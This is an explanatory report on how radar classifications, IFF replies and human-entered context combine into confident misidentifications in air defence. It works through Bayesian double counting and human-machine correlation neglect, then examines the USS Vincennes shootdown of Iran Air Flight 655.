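# Misidentification under time pressure: how machine classifications and human-entered context combine into confident errors

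## How an air-defence crew identifies a radar contact

Misidentification in air defence means mistaking an aircraft for something it is not, and then firing on it or letting it through. The best-known cases are false alarms, in which a crew calls a harmless aircraft hostile. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board. In March 2003 a US Army Patriot missile battery destroyed a British Tornado strike aircraft returning to base, killing both of its crew. In each case, a machine's reading and something people had supplied or failed to supply, such as an intelligence warning or a set of radio codes, pointed to the same wrong identity. The result was a confident error, which is a wrong identification that the people acting on it believe to be well supported.

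Such errors build up in small steps, most of them reasonable at the time. Suppose a warship is in a narrow gulf when an aircraft takes off from a coastal airfield 47 nautical miles away, and nobody on the ship knows whose aircraft it is.

### From echo to track

The ship's radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes. The direction and delay of an echo give the aircraft's position and altitude, and a run of echoes gives its course and speed. Most of the radars discussed here supply little else. A typical pulse lasts about a microsecond, during which radio waves travel some 300 metres, so the pulse is several times longer than any aircraft and blurs its shape. The Office of Technology Assessment (1993) wrote in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a study for the US Congress, that targets appear "just as blobs". The Vincennes carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced radar and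 combat system, which had the same limit. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was "still a matter for human judgment".

A radar echo can also carry clues to the type of aircraft. The spinning fan blades of a jet engine slightly shift the frequency of the returning waves, in a pattern that differs between engines, and a sophisticated radar can detect it. But the pattern identifies only the engine, and very different aircraft can use the same one. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the method should separate fighters from transports, but not always military transports from civil ones, because the Boeing 757 and the military C-17 can fly with the same engine.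 The method also depends on the angle of view. Radars with pulses short enough to resolve an aircraft's outline were still in development in 1993, and they needed a catalogue of how every potentially hostile aircraft looks from every side.

Before a crew can discuss a radar contact, a computer or an operator has to judge that the detections come from a real object and open a record for it, called a track. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's air-defence manual for all US forces, describes a track as "a digital representation of an object". The track holds the object's position, speed and altitude, and an identity label such as friend, unknown or hostile. On Aegis ships, the computers merge data from several sensors into one track file, according to NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ship systems.

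The system also gives the track a number, which people type to call up the record and say over their headsets when they talk about the aircraft. A data link, the network over which ships, aircraft and batteries share tracks, carries the record to other units. In the Gulf in 1988 this was Link 11. Two ships may number the same aircraft separately, and when their systems settle on one number, the other can be reused for a different object. An officer who asks about the old number can then get accurate information about the wrong aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also warn that units on a link do not all see the same identity information, because their equipment handles the messages differently. For that reason, they advise planners to consider limiting the number of identity labels.

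The display also affects what the senior officers see. On the large screens of the Vincennes, an operator could attach a typed tag of up to 24 characters to any track, so a guess could appear beside the symbol for everyone to read. Those screens could not show altitude in real time. Officers had to look at a separate small readout for it, although altitude was one of the few measurements that might provide evidence against the guess.

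### Replies, wrong replies and silence

The crew also uses identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator on the ship sends a radio signal, and a transponder aboard the aircraft automatically replies with a code. Civil and military transponders use the same pair of frequencies, so air-traffic control and air defence can use the same technique.

The questions come in several types, or modes. Modes 1 and 2 call for military codes. Air-traffic controllers use Mode 3, and both airliners and military aircraft reply to it. The related Mode C returns the aircraft's altitude. Mode 4 is encrypted, so only a transponder with the right key can reply correctly.

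A valid Mode 4 reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Replies in the other modes are weaker evidence, since a pilot can choose what to transmit. Before the 1988 shootdown, US forces in the Gulf had seen Iranian military aircraft reply in Modes 1, 2 and 3, at times while following airline routes. A genuine reply can also come from the wrong aircraft. An Aegis operator who interrogated a contact by hand set a range gate, the window of distance from which the equipment accepted replies. The gate did not move with the contact, so unless the operator moved it, the equipment kept accepting replies from the distance where the contact had been. In weather that carries radio waves unusually far, it could pick up a reply from another aircraft, even one on the ground.

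A missing reply is weaker evidence that a contact is hostile than it seems. As the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, question-and-answer systems identify only friends, and a missing reply does not separate enemies from other aircraft. Airliners do not carry Mode 4, and in 1993 most American allies did not use the American system widely either. A friend's transponder may also have failed without the pilot's knowledge. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), ground crew checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. The British board of inquiry nonetheless concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that might not have shown in the cockpit.

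The interrogating unit can also be at fault. The Patriot battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, although every coalition aircraft used that mode. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, even though a transponder without power would presumably have replied in neither mode. The services already knew about problems with IFF. In November 2001 a Pentagon council had ordered work to strengthen Mode 4 procedures. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) resulted from that order and was published three months before the Tornado was lost.

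The weight a crew should give a missing reply depends on whose aircraft are in the area. Where the United States has overwhelming control of the air, most unidentified aircraft are likely to be friendly, and the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that failure to answer would then probably not justify firing.

### Where the label comes from

By now the ship has a track, a number and perhaps a Mode 3 reply. Somebody or something still has to choose a label.

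Software can identify contacts by rule. One rule active on the Vincennes relabelled unknown tracks as assumed enemies if they flew at 55,000 feet or higher, at 1,150 to 2,200 knots and at least 30 miles away. An airliner climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots is far too low and slow to match. Such a rule is the simplest form of classifier, a fixed procedure that turns measurements into a category. Patriot's software also used rules, and recognised missiles partly by their flight path. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that automatic identification saves work and time in a crowded sky, but warn that it can also lead crews to shoot at friends and civilians or to protect an enemy by mistake.

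Crews also apply rules that planners write. They count an aircraft as friendly if it keeps to the agreed corridors, heights and times, and may count it as hostile if it strays and nothing else identifies it. In formation assessment, which the joint manual describes as "guilt by association", crews give one aircraft's identity to others that fly in support of it.

Operators supply identities directly when they type a label or tag, or call out an aircraft type over the headset. They also do so indirectly, often hours earlier, when they load codes, place a range gate or set the direction a radar treats as north. A mistake in any of these appears on the screen as if it were a measurement.

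Expectations come from briefings, intelligence and recent experience. Ships in the Gulf had warnings of some unusual attack around the Fourth of July weekend in 1988. A standing order stated that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that seemed to operate in a "normal" manner until the last moment, which made ordinary behaviour much less reassuring. Recent experience also led crews to expect a threat. In the month before the shootdown, US ships there challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and 125 of those challenges went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Crews therefore had very little experience of questioning airliners, even though at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week that July.

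Human-entered context here means everything that people feed into the system or tell the crew: typed labels, codes, alignment settings, flight schedules, intelligence warnings and spoken reports. This report groups these very different inputs because their origins get lost as they are passed on. An officer who hears "F-14" cannot tell from the word alone whether it is based on a radio reply, a colleague's inference or a briefing from the previous week. Two reports that sound independent may come from the same person.

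### From label to permission to fire

A new track needs a label before there is any evidence about it, so the default matters a good deal. In 1988 the orders for US ships in the Gulf labelled every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Few people would dispute the assumption that an aircraft seen taking off from an enemy airfield is an enemy, but this airfield served airliners as well as fighters, so a scheduled flight received a hostile-sounding label because of where it began. After the shootdown, the head of US Central Command undertook to have that guidance corrected.

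The label alone did not permit anyone to fire. The rules of engagement set out when a crew may use its weapons. The 1988 rules required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and engaging it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. This exception matters most here because both the Vincennes and the Patriot battery fired in self-defence. Crews infer hostile intent from behaviour, such as when an aircraft keeps approaching, does not turn away and does not respond to radio warnings. An airliner on its usual route does all of these things if its pilot is not listening on the warning frequency.

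A default label affects that interpretation. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs argued that the mistaken report of an F-14 fighter had not been critical in 1988, because without it the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Nobody can test this claim, and the chairman was defending the captain's decision. If he was right, though, the default label contributed much to that decision, and it was in place before anyone misread anything.

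US doctrine separates the authority to assign an identity, to prepare an attack and to carry it out, and a higher headquarters normally keeps control of fire against aircraft. A battery that has lost all contact with its headquarters decides alone, under the rules and instructions it already has. The weapons control status determines whether a crew may fire at an "unknown" contact. Under "weapons free" a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at what it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order.

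Strict settings that protect friendly aircraft also limit defence against hostile ones. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries were on permanent hold against aircraft. They shot down no friendly aircraft, despite many intrusions into their zones, but they also played essentially no part in defence against enemy aircraft.

A crew can identify a contact without being certain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define combat identification as a characterisation accurate enough "to support an engagement decision", and they leave the commander to balance confidence against the risk of error. Under heavy attack, a commander may knowingly accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real threat. The definition has barely changed. The April 2023 edition replaced "attaining" with "achieving", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

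### How much time there is

The time available is the distance the aircraft covers between first detection and the last useful moment to fire, divided by its closing speed. The Vincennes detected the aircraft at 47 miles, the figure given above. The chairman put the closing speed at five to six miles a minute and thought the captain had to act before the aircraft came much nearer than ten miles. That left about 37 miles, which the aircraft would cover in between six and seven and a half minutes.

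The inner limit depends on the range of the attacker's weapons and on the distance the defending missile needs to leave its launcher, turn and home in. The investigators gave Iran's Maverick missiles a maximum range of 13 miles, so a captain who waited until the aircraft was 10 miles away had already accepted some risk. The defending missile is useless inside its minimum range, and a captain also wants room for a second shot if the first one misses. In 1988 the interception came 38 seconds after the captain turned the firing key, enough time for an aircraft at that speed to cover about three and a half miles.

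The person who decides gets only part of this time, because operators need some of it to notice the track, query it, issue warnings and report upwards. The captain of the Vincennes, who was also fighting small boats, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before the decision. A contact moving at 1,150 knots, the lowest speed in the Aegis rule quoted earlier, covers the same 37 miles in under two minutes. The Patriot crew, who believed a missile was coming at them, had about one minute.

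Waiting also helps, because each radar sweep adds evidence. The British board thought that if the Patriot crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the contact had been a missile, the same delay might have killed the crew.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Official investigations reconstruct single events. Where recordings survive, as they did from the Vincennes, investigators can establish what data the system held at a given second and compare it with what witnesses remember. Investigations cannot produce an error rate, because they do not cover the contacts that crews identify correctly. Interviews and simulator studies with naval crews help show which cues experienced officers attend to and what they do with cues that do not fit.

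Researchers need experiments to find out whether an aid causes errors or is merely present when they happen. They can vary the aid's reliability, the way it displays confidence or the time limit, and count the mistakes, although participants have far less to lose than a captain facing an approaching aircraft. Probability theory can provide a standard for judging both participants and crews by showing how much a few weak reports should change their beliefs about a contact.

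## Theory: how weak reports add up to a confident error

Bayes' rule, the standard result in probability theory for revising a belief, shows how far one report should move a crew's view of a contact. The calculation starts from a base rate, which is the share of all aircraft met that are hostile. It also uses the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is not. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 1 in 50 is the same as odds of 1 to 49, and

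odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that an area sees 1,000 friendly aircraft for every hostile one, that 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply to an IFF interrogation, and that hostile aircraft never reply. A hostile aircraft is then 50 times as likely to be silent as a friendly one. But multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 1,000 by 50 gives odds of only 1 to 20, so the probability that a silent aircraft is hostile is 1/21, or about 5%. The 1,000 friendly aircraft produce 20 silent contacts, and the hostile one adds one more.

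Silence may be much weaker evidence than that. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), a study for the Pentagon's air and missile defence planners, uses an invented set of sensors in which 40% of friendly aircraft fail to reply and 10% of hostile ones appear to reply correctly. With those rates, silence multiplies the odds by 2.25 instead of 50, and the probability in the example falls to about 0.2%.

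### The same reading, heard twice

Suppose that 1 contact in 50 is hostile and that an operator reads a military code with a likelihood ratio of 30. The odds that the contact is hostile rise from 1:49 to 30:49, a probability of 38%. The crew has good reason to worry, but the aircraft is still more likely to be harmless than hostile.

A colleague at the next console then also says "military code". If the officer in charge treats this as new evidence and multiplies by 30 again, the odds become 900 to 49 and the probability appears to be 95%. But if the colleague was looking at the same reply on the same display, the second report adds no information about the aircraft, and the probability is still 38%.

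Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the reports are independent given the aircraft's true identity. Two good reports will usually agree because both depend on what the aircraft is, but their errors must be unrelated. Suppose the contact is an airliner and the first operator calls it military. If that makes the second operator more likely to call it military too, the reports are not independent, and the second should count for less. The second report's likelihood ratio should compare how probable that report is under each identity, given the first report. A second operator who only reads out the same screen would say "military code" whichever identity is true, so the ratio is 1.

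Many real reports overlap only in part. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper about false positives in science done with AI, treats correlated observations as a smaller effective number of independent ones. In its simplest model, n equally informative reports with correlation ρ between their errors carry as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reports. At a correlation of 0.5, two matching reports count as one and a third, which would put the contact above at about 66%. Adding more reports helps little, because at that correlation any number of them counts as fewer than two independent reports.

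Shared displays and voice circuits readily produce such correlations. An operator types a guess as a tag on the large screen, a second operator reads the tag and repeats it over the headset, and an officer hears a report that sounds like confirmation. The second operator may sincerely believe the report, having seen the tag while interpreting an ambiguous readout.

Engineers who design sensor networks call this problem data incest. Stone Soup's *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for a tracking-software toolkit, demonstrates it in a simulation with two sensors. One sensor sends its data to the final processor both directly and through an intermediate processor, which merges them with the other sensor's data. The final tracks have less stated uncertainty than those from a network without the duplicate route, even though both networks receive the same measurements, so a naive observer would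 think the faulty network was better. In software, the problem can be fixed by deleting one connection.

The duplicate route is harder to find when people are part of the network. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) describes experiments in which pairs of people gave judgements, saw each other's responses and revised their own until both settled. Patterns of communication that could cause double counting appeared in 79% of the experiments. The participants did not record their private observations, so nobody can tell how often double counting changed an answer.

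Data links between ships have a similar weakness. In *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, Bodenmüller points out that a link such as Link 16 transmits the final identity, so the receiving unit cannot assess the evidence behind it. Bodenmüller recommends sending the likelihoods from each source instead. NATO knows about the general problem, and its standard *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009) has a chapter on dependencies between sources.

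Unanimous agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million cases. With a correlation of 0.5 in the model's underlying scores, all 14 were wrong in about 1.5% of cases.

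### How sure is sure enough to fire

A probability does not settle whether to shoot. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile. Firing risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Holding fire risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × C(miss). Firing has the lower expected cost when

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is four times as bad as the other error, the threshold is 20%. Captains in the Gulf in 1988 had reason to fear a miss, since an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles the year before.

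The contact with the military code, at 38%, falls between these two thresholds. A captain who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm should fire at it, although the aircraft is probably harmless. At exactly 20%, four in every five such shots would destroy the wrong aircraft, and the captain would still be applying the rule correctly. A wrongful shootdown therefore doesn't prove that the captain reasoned badly about identity, because it can also follow from a judgement about how much worse one error is than the other. Firing at the silent contact, at 5%, would make sense only if a miss were more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

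Double counting does the most harm to cautious crews. A captain willing to fire at 20% certainty would fire at 38% anyway. A captain who wants to be 90% sure would hold fire at 38%, and would shoot only because counting the same reading more than once made the figure appear to be 95%.

Ralston applied the same reasoning to four sources: IFF, visual sighting, a radar method for recognising aircraft types, and a data link. With 90% of contacts friendly and the losses the study assumed, the combined likelihood ratio had to exceed 81 before "hostile" became the label with the lowest expected loss. The strongest combination of evidence for "hostile" multiplies the odds by 2.25 for IFF silence, 5 for a sighting, 6 for the radar method and 4 for the link. The total is 270, well above the threshold, but multiplying the factors this way requires the sources to be independent. Ralston assumed they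 were, while noting that a network report may reflect earlier sightings or electronic checks. If the link is repeating one of the other sources, its factor should be 1 instead of 4, and the total falls to 67.5, which is too low to justify a "hostile" label.

When 99% of contacts are friendly, the threshold rises to 891, which no combination of sensor reports can reach. The policy with the lowest expected loss with those sensors is then never to declare anything hostile.

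When 90% of aircraft are friendly, the rule with the lowest expected loss is cautious about the label "hostile", giving it to only 0.06% of friendly aircraft but also to only 13% of hostile ones. Another 65% of hostile aircraft are labeled "unknown, assume enemy", along with 4.4% of friendly aircraft. Because friendly aircraft are so much more common, they make up nearly two in five of the contacts with that label. In Ralston's scheme the label does not normally lead to an attack, so a crew that treats it as nearly the same as "hostile" defeats its purpose.

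The NATO process that Bodenmüller describes has the same parts. Software looks up how probable each sensor's output is for each class of object, multiplies these probabilities across sources, and applies a "force mix ratio", meaning the base rate. It then uses a table of losses to recommend the identity with the lowest expected loss. It also warns the operator when two sources give strong but conflicting evidence, or when the combined evidence favours a class that the base rate makes very unlikely.

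### Evidence against the clock

In practice a captain can also wait, and each radar sweep or radio reply then shifts the odds a little towards hostile or harmless. An ideal decider keeps a running total of this evidence and acts once more of it is no longer worth the delay. Early on, the decider should wait for high certainty either way. There is less to gain from waiting as the last useful moment to fire approaches, and at that deadline the decider must compare the accumulated probability with the firing threshold.

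Less time means more errors even without panic or carelessness. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives the accuracy of an ideal decider who sees n independent cues, when the two identities are equally common and the two errors equally bad. That accuracy is Φ(√(θn/2)), where θ measures how informative one cue is and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The paper does not model time, but each radar sweep can be treated as one cue, so a shorter time allows fewer cues. With θ set at 0.5 for illustration, the error rate is 2.3% after 16 sweeps, 15.9% after four and 30.9% after one.

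The ideal decider's confidence also reflects how little it has seen. After four sweeps, its average confidence is 84%, the same as its accuracy. A deadline by itself therefore explains wrong decisions but not overconfident ones. One possible cause of overconfidence is that a hurried crew has no time to ask where a report came from. Later sections cover how time limits affect real people.

More time helps only if new evidence can expose the earlier mistake, as the Tornado's changing flight path probably would have done. If a range gate stays in the wrong place, every new interrogation can return the same wrong reply. A crew that treats ten such replies as independent evidence will grow more certain, even though all ten come from the same error.

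Under Bayes' rule, the order in which independent reports arrive also makes no difference, but it can affect people's judgments. *Recency effect disappears when information is integrated from independent perceptual sources* (2025) describes an experiment in which four people judged pairs of brief signals of different strength, each over more than a thousand trials. They were more accurate when the weaker signal came first, but only if both signals came from the same source. This suggests that when reports come from a single source, people can give too much weight to the latest one, though a laboratory task with four people is weak evidence about a warship's crew.

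### An expectation that counts twice

An intelligence warning is a legitimate reason to raise the base rate. Suppose a warning multiplies the odds of an attack by five. The odds of 1 to 49 in the earlier example become 5 to 49, a probability of about 9%. An operator then sees an altitude readout that flickers up and down and fits either identity equally well. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability should stay at 9%.

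But the operator who has heard the warning may see a descent. If the expectation makes the readout seem five times more probable from an attacker, the odds become 25 to 49, a probability of 34%. The operator has now counted the warning twice, once in the base rate and once in what seems to be a measurement. With a firing threshold of 20%, counting it the second time is enough to change the decision. The investigators of the Vincennes shootdown considered a similar explanation, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

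This form of double counting is especially hard to detect because the operator honestly reports an observation. An officer who knows about the warning and hears "descending" cannot separate what the operator saw from what the operator expected to see.

A related effect occurs when software combines evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer that was already plausible to the model than when it doesn't, even if both kinds of error are equally frequent. Tests that feed a system arbitrary wrong values can miss this effect. The finding concerns language models, not radar operators, but any trial of an identification aid that inserted random mistakes would have a similar blind spot for the mistakes that matter most, which are those the crew is already inclined to believe.

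Expectations can also change how strongly a piece of evidence counts. The Gulf order was about suicide attackers who behave normally. If, for illustration, 10% of attackers and 1% of harmless aircraft fly oddly, an odd path multiplies the odds of an attack by 10, while an ordinary path multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. A crew that believes this is right to take only a little comfort from ordinary behaviour, but to be consistent it must take some, because if an odd path raises the probability of an attack, an ordinary one must lower it.

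### Combining a person with a machine

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) models what happens when one of the two reports comes from a person and the other from a machine. The study compared about 29,000 classifications of distorted photographs by 145 people with those of five image classifiers. Its model assigns each person and machine a score for every possible label and estimates how strongly the scores are correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two machines. Because of this lower correlation, a person and a machine together could outperform two people or two machines, as long as the person and the machine were fairly close in accuracy.

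*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a very different task. Errors correlated at 0.41 in its human–model pairs and at 0.60 between two AI models.

Confidence ratings mattered too. On the most distorted images, Steyvers and colleagues reached 63.6% accuracy by combining bare labels and 74.8% by adding both sides' confidence and a correction for typical mistakes. This supports passing on "probably military, low confidence" instead of "military".

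These results are encouraging, but they depend on people and machines making their judgements separately, a condition that combat systems tend to break. The people in the study classified the images themselves, and a statistical model combined the answers afterwards. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) explicitly states the usual assumption that neither side sees the other's output before forming its own judgement. An operator who sees a contact already labelled "assumed enemy" has been given a classification before making their own.

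*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models overlap, the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. In its medical example, a disease affects 1 patient in 1,000, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of true cases and 1% of healthy patients. A single flag makes the disease 6.5% likely, and two independent flags make it 83.1% likely. If both flags rest entirely on the same features of the same X-ray, the second should add almost nothing. A person who ignores the overlap, an error known as correlation neglect, will still treat the second flag as independent confirmation.

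Kong and colleagues work out when counting shared evidence twice makes a person less accurate than they would be without the machine. If the person ignores the overlap completely and gives the machine full weight, this can happen once more than half of the machine's evidence is shared. At 90% overlap, the machine reduces accuracy unless it has at least 80% as much information as the person. In part of the range below 80%, a somewhat better machine makes the joint decision worse, because it supplies more shared evidence to count twice.

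By their formulas, a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone drops only to 75.2% with a machine that has 40% as much information and 90% overlap. But the main version of their model assumes that both answers are equally common, and it scores only whether the final choice is right. In that version, if person and machine hold exactly the same evidence, counting it twice never changes which answer looks more likely, so accuracy stays the same while confidence rises sharply. Such accuracy scores understate the danger in air defence, where attackers are rare, the two kinds of error are not equally harmful, and inflated confidence can itself lead to a launch, as in the jump from 38% to 95%.

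People may ignore the overlap between an AI's evidence and their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists with an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. Its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. In the model that best fitted their behaviour, the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own and also gave it too little weight.

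Kong and colleagues found less neglect of overlap, and ruled out complete neglect, in data from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. The workers gave the chatbot only about a quarter of the weight they should have, but its help still raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%. Overlap was low in that study, roughly 7% for one chatbot and 13% for the other. It is presumably much higher on a warship, where most of what an operator knows about a contact comes from the same combat system that labels it.

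### What the models leave out

The formulas need numbers that nobody has measured well. Ralston thought estimating how sensors perform would be the hardest part of applying the method, and suggested a panel of experts as a stopgap. The results are sensitive to such guesses. In the example of the silent contact, if 0.2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply instead of 2%, the probability that the contact is hostile rises from 5% to 33%. If 20% fail to reply, the probability falls to 0.5%.

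An enemy can also change the likelihood ratios deliberately. Once attackers know that crews trust a certain code or flight corridor, they have a reason to use it, and ratios based on last month's traffic no longer hold. The models of human and machine judgement do not include such an opponent. They mostly describe one person with one machine and leave out the chain of command, in which a junior operator has to weigh their own doubts against a senior officer's stated view.

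A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A contact may stand at 50% because strong reports conflict, or because there are hardly any reports and the figure is mostly a starting assumption. The two cases call for different actions, since a crew can try to resolve a conflict by checking the sources of the reports. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* uses a different mathematical framework for this reason, and holds that an automated system should convey ignorance and ambiguity to its users as well as uncertainty.

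All the calculations above also assume that each report is about the contact in question. A stray IFF reply or a reused track number breaks that assumption, and a model accounts for the chance of such a mix-up only if someone thought to include it.

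## The investigation of USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes tracked Iran Air Flight 655 for seven minutes and eight seconds, from just after take-off at Bandar Abbas until the first of two missiles hit it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. The US Department of Defense published his report with review comments by General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

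The investigators had unusually good evidence. The ship's tapes recorded the position, altitude and radio replies of every contact, and most of the operators' button presses. The tapes did not show what the captain and his two closest advisers had called up on their consoles. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School study, points out that the ship recorded its radio circuits but not its internal voice circuits. Most of what the crew said to one another is therefore known only from memory.

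### What the crew had reason to expect

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 of its crew. Dotterway (1992) writes in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* that a US early-warning aircraft had reported the jet to the frigate. After the attack, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which emphasised that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first.

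In the summer of 1988, the crews were watching for F-14s. Iran moved at least one of these American-built fighters, and possibly three, to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and F-14s flew daily patrols from there until 2 July. The warning the Vincennes received on 26 June described them as a threat to allied aircraft. Other messages suggested that Iran was adapting aircraft to attack ships, but *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short account by the director of the US Navy's history command, notes that there was no intelligence of F-14s with air-to-surface missiles.

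Bandar Abbas was also a civil airport. Flight 655 was scheduled to leave at 0620 GMT but left at 0647. The identification supervisor, the operator responsible for labelling contacts, checked the schedule when the track appeared, but the crew did not find the flight. Cox attributes this partly to the dark room, the delay and a difference in time zones. The time difference could easily have confused the check, because the schedule gave 9:50 in Iranian time and the ship's clocks, half an hour behind, read 9:47 at take-off. Anyone who forgot the difference would have thought the flight was almost on time, when it was 27 minutes late.

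The ship was also fighting Iranian small boats. At 0615 its helicopter had reported fire from the boats. The Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery went after them and opened fire at 0643, four minutes before the airliner took off. At 0650 the Vincennes's forward gun jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its other gun, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. Captain Will Rogers considered the boats the more immediate danger and kept his own display on them.

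Rogers relied for the air picture on the ship's best air-warfare officer, who sat beside him as an adviser and also had to talk to headquarters by radio. A less experienced officer had taken over the post that normally coordinated air defence, and Crist thought this change had removed a check on the information coming from the operators.

### Seven minutes and eight seconds

The table shows the recorded flight alongside events in the combat information centre, the darkened room from which the crew directed combat. Ranges are in nautical miles.

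| Time (GMT) | Recorded range and altitude | In the combat information centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 miles, 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 0648 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The computer changes the track number from 4474 to 4131 |
| 0649 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Operators begin radio warnings |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor announces an F-14, and an operator tags the track "F-14" |
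| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare adviser tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 20 miles; another officer calls out "possible COMAIR" |
| 0652 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 0653 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | Late in this minute, an operator begins to report a descent |
| 0654:05 | Under 12 miles, over 12,300 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 0654:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

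The airliner's recorded speed never exceeded 385 knots, and its course stayed between 202 and 211 degrees.

### A military code from the airfield

Flight 655 replied in Mode 3 with the code 6760 from take-off to impact. The ship's main computer, which tied each reply to a track, recorded only that code for the airliner. The identification supervisor also interrogated contacts by hand with a separate device, whose readings did not always reach the main computer.

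The supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left the runway, which placed the device's range gate over the airfield. The track stayed selected for almost 90 seconds, but the gate did not move with the airliner, which by 0649 was seven miles closer to the ship. Radio waves were carrying unusually far that morning, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have received the ship's interrogation signal and replied. The device showed a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor attributed the reply to the airliner's track.

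Fogarty was confident that the supervisor had matched the code to the wrong aircraft. The code's source is less certain. Crist called a parked aircraft "plausible" but said that nobody could verify it. The timing also fits poorly. The supervisor remembered seeing the code three or four minutes before the engagement, with the aircraft at 9,000 feet. By then the 90 seconds should have been over, and the airliner did not reach 9,000 feet until about 0652. Fogarty also suggested that the crew might have confused the code with the Mode 1 code 11 of an Iranian C-130 transport. That cannot explain the original call, because the C-130 took off as the missiles were leaving the ship.

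The crew had a chance to catch the error. The tactical information coordinator, who kept track of contacts and reported them to other units, interrogated the aircraft again after hearing the Mode 2 report and got only a Mode 3 reply. This should have weakened the case for an F-14, but only slightly, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3. Instead, the coordinator became one of the people most convinced that the aircraft was a fighter.

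### From a code to a name on the display

Some of the crew were thinking of fighters before the code appeared. Several people believed that the ship's signals-intelligence team had reported an Iranian launch as the airliner took off, but they disagreed about whether they had heard F-14s, a possible F-4, or simply that planes had scrambled. The team denied having reported an F-14, although Fogarty thought the first alert had probably come from them.

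At about 0650 the supervisor announced the Mode 2 code and an F-14 to all stations. Within about a minute, the coordinator had reported an F-14 to other units, the air-warfare adviser had reported one to headquarters, and an operator had typed "F-14" beside the track on the large display. In Fogarty's timeline, the supervisor reported a "possible F-14". Crist quotes a firmer version, "breaks as F-14". Without a recording, nobody can tell whether the supervisor expressed doubt that others left out when they repeated the report, or expressed none.

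Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from Bahrain, agreed to the proposed engagement but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Less had no usable live data link and could not check the identification. He later cited the Vincennes's identification of an F-14 as one of his reasons for agreeing. His approval therefore added no evidence about the aircraft, and treating it as confirmation would have meant counting the ship's own report twice.

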